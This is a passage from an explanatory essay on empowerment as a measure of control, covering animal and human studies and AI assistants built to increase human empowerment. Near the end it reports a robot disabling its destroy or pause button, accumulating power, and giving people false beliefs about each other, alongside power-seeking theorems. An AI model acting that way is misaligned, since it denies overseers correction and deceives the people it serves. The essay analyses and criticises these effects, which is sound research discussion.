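The shape of the best sensor depended on where the agent started. When it started up to 11 cells from the source, the detectors formed a compact blob, from which the agent could tell roughly where it was relative to the source. When it started farther away, they formed a thin arc, which gave only the direction. A likely reason is the detectors' limited reach. The agent can get to 41 cells in four steps. A detector could lie exactly on the source, which would pinpoint the agent's position, from 16 of those cells if the agent starts 11 cells away, but from only 9 if it starts 12 cells away.

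The simulation shows that selection for empowerment could fit an animal's senses to its surroundings. It can't show that natural selection works this way, because the program selected for empowerment by design. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, so it favours empowerment only as far as empowerment helps with those. Some fish that live in dark caves, for example, have lost their eyes. This fits the hypothesis, since an eye adds 0 bits of empowerment in the dark. But eyes also use energy, and saving that energy would explain the loss just as well. A stronger test would use empowerment to predict the layout of a real sense organ before anyone had examined it.

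When Klyubin and colleagues instead kept the sensor fixed and evolved the agent's actions, many different designs did equally well. They therefore predict weaker selection on limbs than on senses, except where energy and mechanics restrict the limbs. This prediction is hard to test because energy and mechanics do restrict the limbs of real animals.

In another of their experiments, a robot dog tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. The researchers sometimes put a book there. A program then searched for a one-bit memory that would maximize the robot's empowerment, using only the robot's own actions and readings. Where the book made a clear difference to empowerment, the best memories largely tracked whether it was there. So an agent can discover something relevant about its surroundings by looking for control, without outside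 help, though in this case it took 1,000 random movements and an evolutionary search.

Klyubin and colleagues think it unlikely that organisms measure and maximise empowerment directly, but possible that evolution produces organisms that approximately maximise it. This weaker claim is hard to refute if the horizon is left open. A predator that chases its prey uses energy and gives up options for a while, but it gains options once it has eaten. With a long enough horizon, almost anything that keeps an animal alive raises its empowerment, so a fair test has to fix the horizon in advance.

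### Combining elements

Little Alchemy 2 is an online game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time. Fire and water make steam, and life and clay make a human. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than four million attempts by 29,493 unpaid players.

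In this study, an element's empowerment is the number of other elements it can help to make. "Human" can help to make 83, and "alien" only one. This count differs from the channel capacity of the player's situation because it includes elements that need other ingredients the player may not have yet.

Players don't know these numbers, so the researchers trained neural networks on part of the game and used them to predict the results of the remaining pairs. They then compared each pair a player tried with a random pair the player could have tried. The main rival explanation was uncertainty, a preference for elements the player has rarely used, which is close to novelty. The table gives the regression coefficients, where a larger number means a stronger influence on the choice:

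| Game | Players | Empowerment | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little Alchemy 2 | 29,493 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Tiny Alchemy | 97 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Tiny Pixels | 98 | −0.05 | 0.09 |

The last two are smaller versions the researchers built for an experiment. Both follow the same rules, but Tiny Pixels has scrambled pictures and nonsense names. The preference for empowering elements disappeared in Tiny Pixels, so players of the ordinary game must have used what they know about the world to guess which elements would be useful.

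Expected success is harder to rule out than uncertainty as an alternative explanation. A pair that produces nothing has no empowerment, so players who try pairs that seem likely to work will appear to seek empowerment. To control for this, Brändle and colleagues compared each chosen pair with a random pair that had also worked or also failed. The coefficient fell from 0.38 to 0.08, but this analysis also used the game's actual rules instead of the networks' predictions, so the drop does not exactly measure the effect of this control. Empowerment still explained some of the players' choices, but much of the original effect probably came from players trying pairs they expected to work.

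Players were more likely to continue after making elements with many uses, but successful combinations in themselves were associated with stopping. The researchers suggest that people like to stop after a success.

Even so, the point of the game is to discover elements. An element that leads to 83 others is useful to anyone who wants a large collection, whether or not they care about having options. In the two experimental versions, the researchers also paid people for each new element.

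### Exploring without a goal

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) studied how people explore a simplified version of Crafter when they have no assigned goal. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play for up to 20 minutes without showing them a score. They then compared each person's success at exploring with the entropy of the states that person visited, their information gain and their empowerment.

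People who unlocked more achievements had higher entropy and higher empowerment, but not higher information gain. The researchers note that a player can collect a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising.

The correlation with empowerment is partly built into the calculation. The researchers computed one-step empowerment from the effects each player had actually experienced, then summed it over all states. Because a player's inventory was part of the state, someone who made more tools would tend to have more states in which different actions had different effects. She would get a high total even if she had only wanted the tools.

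In the same paper, for example, one artificial agent received a reward only for achievements and staying healthy, yet it ended up with more empowerment than the children. None of the artificial agents had empowerment as its reward, so the study can't show whether an agent rewarded for empowerment would explore more like a person.

The children may also have been setting their own goals. Among the 10 who talked to themselves enough to be analyzed, those who more often said things like "I need meat!" unlocked more achievements per game (correlation 0.8). This result is exploratory and the group was very small, but it suggests a rival explanation that Lidayan and colleagues did not include in their comparison.

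### Learning what causes what

In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors, Yiu, Allen and colleagues, give a different reason to expect people to seek empowerment. Their argument starts from the interventionist account of causation, in which X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring a storm, so the needle isn't the cause.

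Empowerment identifies causes in the same way, because a needle that someone moves at random shares no information with the weather. Yiu and colleagues conclude that someone who learns an accurate causal model gains empowerment, because she can bring about more outcomes, and that someone who seeks empowerment will also discover causes.

Seeking empowerment could also explain how children learn causes. There are too many possible causal models for a child to compare them all, but she can notice which actions make a difference and combine these simple causal links into larger models. Seeking empowerment would also keep her from getting stuck on random noise, as curious agents can.

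Some of the most suggestive evidence comes from babies. In experiments that Yiu and colleagues review, the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to a baby's foot so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies as young as three months learned to kick to move it. In similar experiments, babies continued even when they barely glanced at the mobile to check it. They smiled when their actions had a consistent effect, but not when the same effect happened regardless of what they did.

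In a more recent version, babies alternated between kicking and lying still. Lying still part of the time makes the mobile move less, so a simple liking for movement doesn't explain the behavior. The behavior fits empowerment, but a baby who wanted information about what her foot was doing might act the same way.

### Choosing a machine

Yiu and colleagues then tested children and adults with three imaginary machines that turn one star into another. The first always makes the same size of star. The second makes a size that depends on the slot the player uses. The third makes random sizes. With three slots, the second machine offers $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits of empowerment and the others offer 0, because their slots don't affect the star's size. The comparison therefore separates empowerment from reliability alone, which the first machine provides, and from variety alone, which the third provides.

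The participants were 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults. When asked to make an extra-small star, 46 per cent of the children and 81 per cent of the adults chose the right slot on the second machine. When asked which machine they would keep for work, 49 per cent of the children and 75 per cent of the adults chose the second machine. Both groups could therefore recognise control and use it.

But these questions gave people something to make, and the second machine was the best tool for it, so it is more revealing to look at which machine they would keep to play with. Of the adults, 59 per cent still chose the second machine. Only 31 per cent of the children did, which is about what would be expected by chance. Both groups chose the random machine more often than they had for the work question. A taste for novelty could explain that shift, but empowerment does not.

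A second experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, used one machine that controlled size while brightness varied randomly, and another that did the reverse. When the goal was to make bigger things, 73 per cent of the children and 80 per cent of the adults chose the size machine, and the results for brightness were similar. This shows that people can ignore variation they don't control, but not that they prefer more empowerment, because both machines offer the same amount.

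### Where causes and control come apart

Learning the truth can reduce how much control someone thinks she has. A gambler might believe that the way she throws the dice affects the result. If she discovered that it doesn't, she would have an accurate causal model. Her estimate of her control would fall, though her actual control would stay the same. If she were trying to maximise that estimate, she would be better off not finding out.

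People can also learn about causes they can't control. Yiu and colleagues give the example that the moon causes the tides, meaning that moving the moon would change them. A fisherman who understands this can plan around the tides. But knowing what makes a distant star explode gives an astronomer almost no new options, so her curiosity needs an explanation other than empowerment.

Control without much causal knowledge is common too. Most drivers know what the accelerator does but not how the engine works. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) reports that, under certain conditions, artificial agents trained on empowerment similarly learn to represent only the features of their world that are relevant to control. It is still unclear whether such a representation is enough to recover the full causal structure of even those features.

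People seem to make a similar compromise. In a causal-learning task run by Dai and colleagues, participants chose the level of detail that let them reach the most goals, even when another model would have been more accurate. Representational empowerment predicted their choices better than information gain did. If this result holds more widely, it would support Gopnik's view that control guides causal learning, but it would also mean that people who seek control don't always learn the most accurate model.

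The link between the two fields is also not yet mathematically exact, because of two gaps that Yiu and colleagues acknowledge. In the standard theory of causal models, experiments come from outside the model, so the theory can't describe a child who uses what she already believes to decide what to try next. The theory behind most agents that maximise empowerment describes how to act but not how to build a causal model.

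### Preparing for an unknown reward

People might value control because it prepares them for whatever they want next. *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control* (Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz, 2025) defines the sense of control as readiness to collect rewards not yet announced. In its experiment, 71 people saw pairs of virtual rooms, each a three-by-three grid, and chose the room they would rather be in over 132 trials. A gold coin would later appear in one of the eight outer cells, and the experimenter would take the best available action to collect it.

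Such a choice could be between two rooms, each with eight cells and four actions. In the first room, each action always leads to its own cell, so the player is certain to get the coin if it appears in one of those four cells. In the second, each action leads to one of two cells with equal probability, and the four actions together cover all eight cells, so the player has an even chance of getting the coin wherever it appears. The overall chance of getting the coin is one half in both rooms. Both rooms also have an empowerment, in the original sense, of 2 bits, because the player's action can always be identified from the outcome.

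The researchers' own measure, "degree-$\ell$ empowerment", can distinguish these rooms. It measures how easily one can reach each cell, and the parameter $\ell$ sets how much certainty matters. Values above 1 favour cells one can reach with certainty, while values below 1 favour cells one might reach. A value of 1 corresponds to maximising expected reward.

The new measure best explained the choices of 50 people, while a simple count of actions was best for 17 and a general model with a separate value for every room was best for 4. Among the 50, about two-thirds favoured possibility and one-third favoured certainty. None had an $\ell$ of exactly 1. So neither expected reward alone nor the original definition of empowerment explained what most people chose. The new measure had an advantage, however, because $\ell$ could be fitted separately to each person. The fitted values correlated with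 people's answers to personality questionnaires, which suggests that $\ell$ reflects a real difference between people.

According to *An integrative framework for the human sense of control*, a measure with the same components also predicted people's preferences when they were preparing to avoid punishments. In all these experiments, however, control had a practical use. Someone who cared only about gold and had an unusual attitude to risk could have made the same choices.

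### A drive or a means?

Having more options helps with most goals, so an animal can seek options without any drive for empowerment. Suppose an agent in a hall can turn left towards one room or right towards three, and will stay for good in the room it picks. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the one it likes best. If it knows its favourite and is patient, it turns right three times in four, only because that's where its favourite usually is.

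Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this in the paper that introduced POWER, their measure of the ability to achieve a range of goals. For any reward function, they considered every version that can be made by swapping rewards between states. Under certain symmetry conditions, if one choice leads to a copy of everything another choice leads to, plus more, the optimal policy favours the first choice for at least half of those versions. This is what they mean when they say that optimal policies "tend to seek power".

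David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that such theorems fall well short of showing that artificial agents are likely to seek power. He is writing about the dangers of AI, but similar caution applies to animals. The theorem counts possible goals, but evolution doesn't pick goals at random. A koala eats almost nothing but eucalyptus, so it has little use for a spot near ten other kinds of tree. The theorem also concerns optimal behaviour, which animals may not achieve, and it doesn't show what goes on in their heads.

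The theorem still weakens the evidence for a drive, because it shows that option-seeking can occur without one. In the hall, a pure option-seeker always turns right, while an agent with a known favourite does so three times in four. Ten right turns in a row, each with a new and unrelated favourite, would be about 18 times as likely from the option-seeker. But if the second agent has to choose a side before it learns its favourite, turning right is its best choice too. Both agents then turn right every time, and no number of repetitions can distinguish them. The gold-coin experiment has this structure.

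Jacob Cannell's forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* treats this convergence as a point in empowerment's favour. He argues that people's drives for power, knowledge, status and fun are forms of empowerment or steps towards it. He excepts sexual attraction, love and altruism, since an organism that sought only empowerment would never mate. Critics doubt that empowerment can stand in for so much of what people value. It is difficult to settle the disagreement with everyday examples, because someone who studies medicine gains options whether she wants options, wants to cure people or is just interested in the body.

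Evolution can also make individuals want something for its own sake because it was useful to their ancestors. Sugar gave our ancestors energy, for example, but people enjoy sweetness even in a drink with no calories. Researchers can test whether people want empowerment in the same way by making options useless and seeing whether people still want them.

An experimenter could offer people two rooms with the same fixed payment and tell them that nothing they do there will affect what happens later. In one room, each of four buttons turns on a different light. In the other, the same lights come on equally often but at random. If people will pay a small fee for the first room, neither expected reward nor the variety of lights can explain their choice. If they keep paying after long experience of getting nothing for it, a habit of treating control as useful becomes a poor explanation too. A drive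 for empowerment in particular also predicts that they will pay more for eight different lights than for four, but no more for eight buttons that produce the same four lights.

Experiments of roughly this kind provide some evidence. When researchers kept expected value and the unpredictability of outcomes equal, people still preferred sets of actions that led to clearly different outcomes. In 1980, the psychologists Charles Catania and Terje Sagvolden found that pigeons tended to prefer having several keys to peck over having one, although the food was the same. But the extra keys gave the pigeons no more control over the food, so they may have liked choice itself, which isn't quite the same as empowerment.

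## Can a machine be made to increase someone else's empowerment?

People use their options even when they don't want them for their own sake, so a helper could be useful without knowing what anyone wants. Suppose a man in a wheelchair is in a hall with four doors, all too heavy for him to open. He can only stay where he is, so his empowerment is 0 bits. A robot that doesn't know which room he wants can still prop open two of the doors. He can then be in any of three places, which gives him 1.58 bits. With all four doors open, he has 2.32 bits.

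A helper that maximises a person's empowerment doesn't need to infer their goal. The usual alternative is to infer the goal from the person's behaviour and then help with it. But people make mistakes, change their minds and sometimes don't know what they want, and a helper that guesses wrong will work towards the wrong outcome. When the helper maximises the person's empowerment, the actions in the formula are the person's rather than the helper's, and the helper's behaviour is part of the channel that links those actions to later states.

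### A companion in a dungeon

In 2016 Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, applied this idea to the computer-controlled companions that accompany players in video games. Programmers usually script these characters, and the scripts break down in situations that nobody foresaw. The new companion instead picks the action $a$ with the highest weighted sum of three expected empowerments:

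$$a^*=\arg\max_a\big(0.5\,\mathbb{E}[E^{P}]+0.2\,\mathbb{E}[E^{C}]+0.3\,\mathbb{E}[E^{T}]\big).$$

$E^P$ is the player's empowerment and $E^C$ is the companion's own, which matters because the companion has to stay alive to help. $E^T$, or transfer empowerment, is the channel capacity from the companion's actions to the player's sensors. It keeps the companion in places where its actions could affect the player.

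The test was a simple dungeon game in which characters take turns to move, shoot or wait. Looking two moves ahead, the companion shot an enemy that was about to kill the player. It also followed the player through a narrow corridor. A corridor leaves the companion few options, so without transfer empowerment it would have stayed in the middle of the room. When enemies threatened both of them, the companion saved itself first if the player would only be wounded, but sacrificed itself if the player would otherwise die.

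In one of its two failures, the plain formula made the companion ignore an attack unless it could foresee the player's death within its short lookahead, because a wounded player in this game can do everything a healthy one can. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by making actions fail more often as health drops. With three of four health points left, each action has a one in four chance of doing nothing, so every wound now reduces empowerment.

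The companion also tended to avoid the player, because it predicted that the player was as likely to shoot it as to make any other move. The researchers removed such fatal actions from its predictions. So even a helper that has no information about a person's goals may need some information about how people behave.

The researchers judged the companion by watching it in scenarios they had designed, and chose the weights by trial and error. Nobody tested whether human players liked having it around.

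### Counting what a person actually does

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues took a different approach in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). According to *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, their program simulates random actions from the person's current state and measures the variance of the final states. It treats more variance as more empowerment and doesn't need to search for the best action probabilities.

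However, variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. Someone on a line who can reach only the points −10 and 10, and reaches each equally often, has a variance of 100 and an empowerment of 1 bit. Someone who can reach the five whole-number points from −2 to 2, again equally often, has a variance of only 2 but an empowerment of 2.32 bits. Variance also rises if the wind blows people about at random, although that gives them no control.

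A deeper problem would remain even with a perfect estimate. A helper might share the controls of a lunar lander with its pilot. The craft can go in several directions in flight but can hardly move once it lands. If the helper's reward for keeping the pilot's options open is large enough, it will keep the craft hovering, although the pilot wants to land.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces the random actions with the person's own. Its helper maximises

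$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,I(A^H_t;\,S_+\mid S_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the robot, $A^H_t$ is the human's action and $S_+$ is a later state at a random time. This is a form of effective empowerment, so the helper earns little for clearing a path that the person never takes. But as with EELMA, the estimator for language-model agents, someone who always does the same thing in the same situation contributes 0 bits, however much the helper does for them.

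The method also trains two contrastive scorers, much as EELMA does, and the difference between their scores is the helper's reward. The helper has to see what the person is doing, which may be hard outside a simulation.

The first test used a grid in which a simulated person walks to a goal while the helper pushes blocks around. With two blocks, the new method and AvE eventually performed about equally well, though the new method learned more slowly. With more blocks, AvE did worse than a helper that acted at random, and the new method did much better than AvE.

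The second test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The "person" was a program trained by imitation. The table gives the average scores:

| Kitchen | New method | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen. It also outperformed a helper that tried to infer the person's reward, but this is weak evidence against inferring goals, because that helper was never much better than a random one and was much worse in the Cramped Room.

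In one episode, a second pot was nearly full, but the helper waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to it. A helper designed to make soup quickly would probably have finished filling the second pot. This one used the person's pot because that gave the person's action more effect.

The paper also proves a link to reward. If $J$ is the person's average reward over many possible goals and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose better actions, then for a long enough horizon

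$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,J.$$

A high value of $\mathcal{E}$ therefore guarantees some average reward. The proof assumes that the possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that the person could eventually reach any state. Because the guarantee covers only the average, a helper can do well across all the places the craft could be and still fail the pilot who wants to land.

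### When several agents seek control

Most of these experiments involve one helper and one person. With more agents, one agent's actions can interfere with another's control. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats this interference as noise. In the earlier Gaussian example, an agent with power 15 and noise variance 1 had 2 bits of empowerment. If a second agent's actions add a variance of 4 to the outcome, the noise variance becomes 5 and the first agent's empowerment falls to

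$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{15}{5}\right)=1\text{ bit}.$$

The second agent's best action probabilities also depend on the first agent's, so the program applies water-filling to each agent in turn, holding the others' probabilities fixed, until no agent's probabilities change much. Each agent then chooses real actions that raise either its own empowerment, which the paper calls egoistic, or another agent's, which it calls altruistic.

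One experiment joined the tips of two motorised pendulums with an elastic tendon. When each pendulum worked for its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the strong one balanced upright and held the weak one back. When their motors were similar, both could balance upright, though each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum would have. When one pendulum instead worked for the other's empowerment, the other got upright with motors too weak to manage it otherwise.

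In a second experiment, 125 simulated birds flew at constant speed, each tending to copy its neighbours' heading. Without any empowerment motive, they all ended up flying the same way, and their average empowerment fell because their neighbours' influence made it hard for each bird to turn. When each bird maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams flying in opposite directions.

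The researchers then had a flock of 100 act to increase one leader's empowerment. The followers lined up with each other and the leader flew against them. The leader's empowerment rose, but the followers gave up their own freedom of direction, because the altruistic rule gives weight only to the leader's control.

### Harm to bystanders

A machine that increases one person's empowerment can do so at the expense of someone who never agreed to it. Suppose Ann and Bob share a building, and a crate blocks part of a corridor. Each can reach four places, so each has 2 bits of empowerment. If a robot pushes the crate in front of Bob's door, Ann can reach 64 places, which raises her empowerment to 6 bits, but Bob can't leave his room, so his falls to 0. A robot that maximises Ann's empowerment will do this, because its objective doesn't include Bob's options.

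Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint by Yang and colleagues in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of computer-generated environments. The percentage would presumably be lower in worlds where people rarely get in each other's way, so it isn't an estimate of how often a household robot would reduce a bystander's empowerment.

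Adding up everybody's empowerment wouldn't protect Bob either. The total rises from 4 bits to 6 when the robot shuts him in.

### Cannell's proposal and its critics

Jacob Cannell, whose forum post traces most human drives back to empowerment, wants AI to empower humanity as a whole. He argues that people's ultimate goals differ and are hard to write down, but almost all of them are easier to reach with more power to act. He concludes that a safe AI only has to empower us and doesn't need a detailed model of human values. This approach is attractive partly because people who keep their options can still correct an AI that has misunderstood them, while an AI that pursues a slightly wrong list of values may leave them no way to object.

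One objection is that people often want to give up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant should not prevent that choice. A helper that maximizes the couple's total empowerment over time has a reason to protect their option to have a child, because that option adds to their empowerment, but the total is higher if they never take it.

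Another objection is that influence is different from welfare. A headache that doesn't stop a person from doing anything doesn't lower their empowerment, and neither does loneliness if it leaves their choices intact. Conversely, the prisoner with 100 coins has a miserable life despite having 100 bits of control. Choosing which variables count could exclude the coins, but someone would then have to decide what matters to people, and Cannell's proposal was meant to avoid most of that work.

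A helper may also gain power itself. A robot that can open more doors can give people more options, so it has a reason to collect keys. Turner and colleagues' theorem suggests that power is useful for most goals, which would likely include empowering people. The dungeon companion's objective explicitly included its own empowerment.

The designer also has to choose which people count as "humanity", and the calculation works for any choice. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that flipping the sign of the objective makes the helper minimise someone's empowerment, which people could use against political opponents.

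### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tried to meet several of these objections with a different measure. They still hold that the helper shouldn't guess what a person wants, but they reintroduce goals by considering a wide range that the person might have. A goal is a set of states, such as those in which the lamp is on.

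For each goal $g$, the robot estimates $C_h(s,g)$, the probability that person $h$ would reach the goal from state $s$ if they tried, with a discount for delay. This estimate uses a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, then define the person's power as

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

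Someone who is certain to reach whichever of $k$ separate goals they choose has $\log_2 k$ bits, as with ordinary empowerment in a deterministic world. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2.

The two rooms from the gold-coin experiment, which both offer 2 bits of ordinary empowerment, show the effect. With each cell as a goal, $\zeta=2$ and no discount, the room with four certain cells still gives 2 bits, but the room with eight cells, each reachable half the time, gives $\log_2(8\times\tfrac14)=1$ bit. Many people in that experiment instead preferred possibility to certainty. Preferring reliability may still be a sensible rule for a robot, even though it doesn't always match what people want.

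Counting mistakes also changes what the robot offers. Suppose a person picks the option they want about 7.4 times as often as any particular wrong one, which corresponds to $\beta=2$ in the standard model of noisy choice. With $\zeta=2$ and no discount, their power depends on the length of the menu:

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Power (bits) | Ordinary empowerment with no mistakes (bits) |
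|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 30 | 20% | 0.31 | 4.91 |

A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer the longest menu it could. Heitzig and Potham's robot would stop at about six options.

For similar reasons, the robot would sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and also makes a mistake one time in ten when asked to confirm, and each step carries a discount of 1 per cent. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability for the goal they have in mind is 0.89. Asking once raises it to 0.96, because a failed confirmation lets the person start again. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because each question takes time and gives the person another chance to make a mistake.

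### Sharing power among people

To protect people like Bob, Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power into

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

A person with little power contributes a large term to the sum, and a person with enormous power contributes almost nothing. The number $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula favours the powerless. Here is what it gives for Ann and Bob with $\xi=1$, if each place they can reach is a separate goal and the robot could also push the crate into a corner:

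| Position of the crate | Ann (bits) | Bob (bits) | Sum | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| In front of Bob's door | 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.02 |
| In the corner | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1.42 |

The robot now chooses the corner. Heitzig and Potham prove that with $\xi=1$, no gain to one other person who starts with 1 bit can make up for taking away someone's last bit, though large enough gains to two people can. With $\xi=2$, even gains to as many as three others can't make up for it. They admit that this is a strong aversion to inequality and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

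The full objective combines $P$ over time and over chance events in a way that penalises periods and outcomes in which people have little power. The robot maximises it only "softly", by choosing better actions more often without always taking the best one. Heitzig and Potham use soft maximisation because they expect their formula to miss something important about power, which an agent that maximised the formula fully might damage.

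The 2025 paper includes a small experiment, while the 2026 paper is purely theoretical. In the experiment, a simulated person in a grid wanted to reach a square behind a locked door. The robot didn't know this and treated every open cell as a possible goal. Heitzig and Potham report that in all five training runs the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce a useful sequence of steps, but the experiment didn't test the formula for sharing power because there was only one person in the grid.

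### Side effects

Heitzig and Potham also list behaviour that people might not like. Some of it follows from simplified cases they analysed, and some is conjecture.

- If the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, it will usually leave the pause button working and disable the other. Destroying it would permanently remove the help it gives. If its help is valuable enough, it may disable the pause button too.
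- It may become more powerful than the people it serves. A robot that does research and shares its results will benefit more than they do from any results that only it can understand.
- It may give people false beliefs about each other if the truth would make them coordinate badly.
- It may let people have the means to harm themselves if it thinks they probably won't use them.

Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. That defence is weakest for the destroy button. The robot maximises softly in case its formula or its model of the world is wrong, which is also when people would most need to destroy it. Heitzig and Potham also call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

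The measure also depends on a list of possible goals and a model of human behaviour. A robot that overestimates people's abilities would also overestimate their power. Because the measure weights goals equally, ten variations on "the lamp is on" count for more than one "I am healthy".

### What a person's behaviour reveals

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig connect this measure to ordinary empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. Suppose the person's goal $G$ is equally likely to be any of $N$ possibilities, and an observer who doesn't know it sees the whole trajectory $\xi$, the sequence of states that follows. (This $\xi$ has nothing to do with the inequality parameter.) Goal revelation is the mutual information $I(G;\xi\mid s)$, or how much the trajectory reveals about the goal. They prove that

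$$B(s)\;\le\; I(G;\xi\mid s)\;\le\; I(A\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\; E(s).$$

The term on the right is a closed-loop version of the person's empowerment that counts the whole trajectory. The term next to it is the directed information from the actions the person actually takes, which can't exceed the empowerment because empowerment is the maximum over all possible behaviours. The goal affects the world only through those actions, so the trajectory can't contain more information about the goal than the actions convey.

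The floor $B(s)$ comes from Heitzig and Potham's power. If goals don't overlap, an observer can guess that the person wanted whatever they got. This guess is usually right when people usually reach their goals. Fano's inequality converts the guess's error rate into a minimum amount of information. With two goals that a person reaches nine times in ten, the floor is 0.53 bits.

None of the inequalities works in reverse, as one of the paper's examples shows. A person has four possible goals and three time steps. One helper gives them a board of seven switches, of which they can flip one or none at each step, but blocks the way to all four goals. Another helper freezes the switches and lets the person go to any goal. The third row of the table adds a helper that opens the way but scrambles the controls, so that trying for one goal always leads to another:

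| Helper | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Goals the person attains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 9 | 0 | none |
| Open way | 3.70 | 2 | all four |
| Open way, scrambled controls | 3.70 | 2 | none |

The switchboard offers eight choices at each of three steps, which gives 9 bits of empowerment. With the open way, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or never, which gives 13 trajectories and 3.70 bits. A helper that maximises empowerment therefore picks the switchboard, even though the person can't get anything they might want there, which proves the objection that influence isn't welfare.

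Goal revelation rules out the switchboard but can't detect the scrambling, because an observer who knows how the controls work can still tell what the person was trying to do. The person might eventually learn the new controls, but until then the problem will show up only in a measure of whether people reach their goals.

In less contrived worlds the measures agree more often. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. The same state had the highest empowerment and the highest revelation in 58 per cent of environments, and the highest revelation and the highest floor in 42 per cent, both far above the 2 per cent expected by chance. But every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, and no controls were scrambled, so neither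 of the failures in the table could occur.

The researchers don't recommend any of the three quantities as a safe objective by itself. They do suggest a way to monitor systems that people already use. It needs two numbers from the records: how often people achieve what they are trying to do, written $\bar P$, and how many of the $N$ possible goals an average trajectory satisfies, written $\bar K$. Goal revelation is then at least

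$$\bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N}+(1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}.$$

With four goals, a success rate of 90 per cent and an average of one satisfied goal per trajectory, the formula gives 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. It gives 0 if the success rate falls to 25 per cent, the level expected by chance, but 0.42 bits if people never get what they are trying for, because constant failure is also informative. Anyone using the formula would therefore also have to watch the success rate, and would need to know what people were trying to do, a requirement the original proposal was designed to avoid. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn against training a system to score well on this measure, because that would corrupt the measurement.
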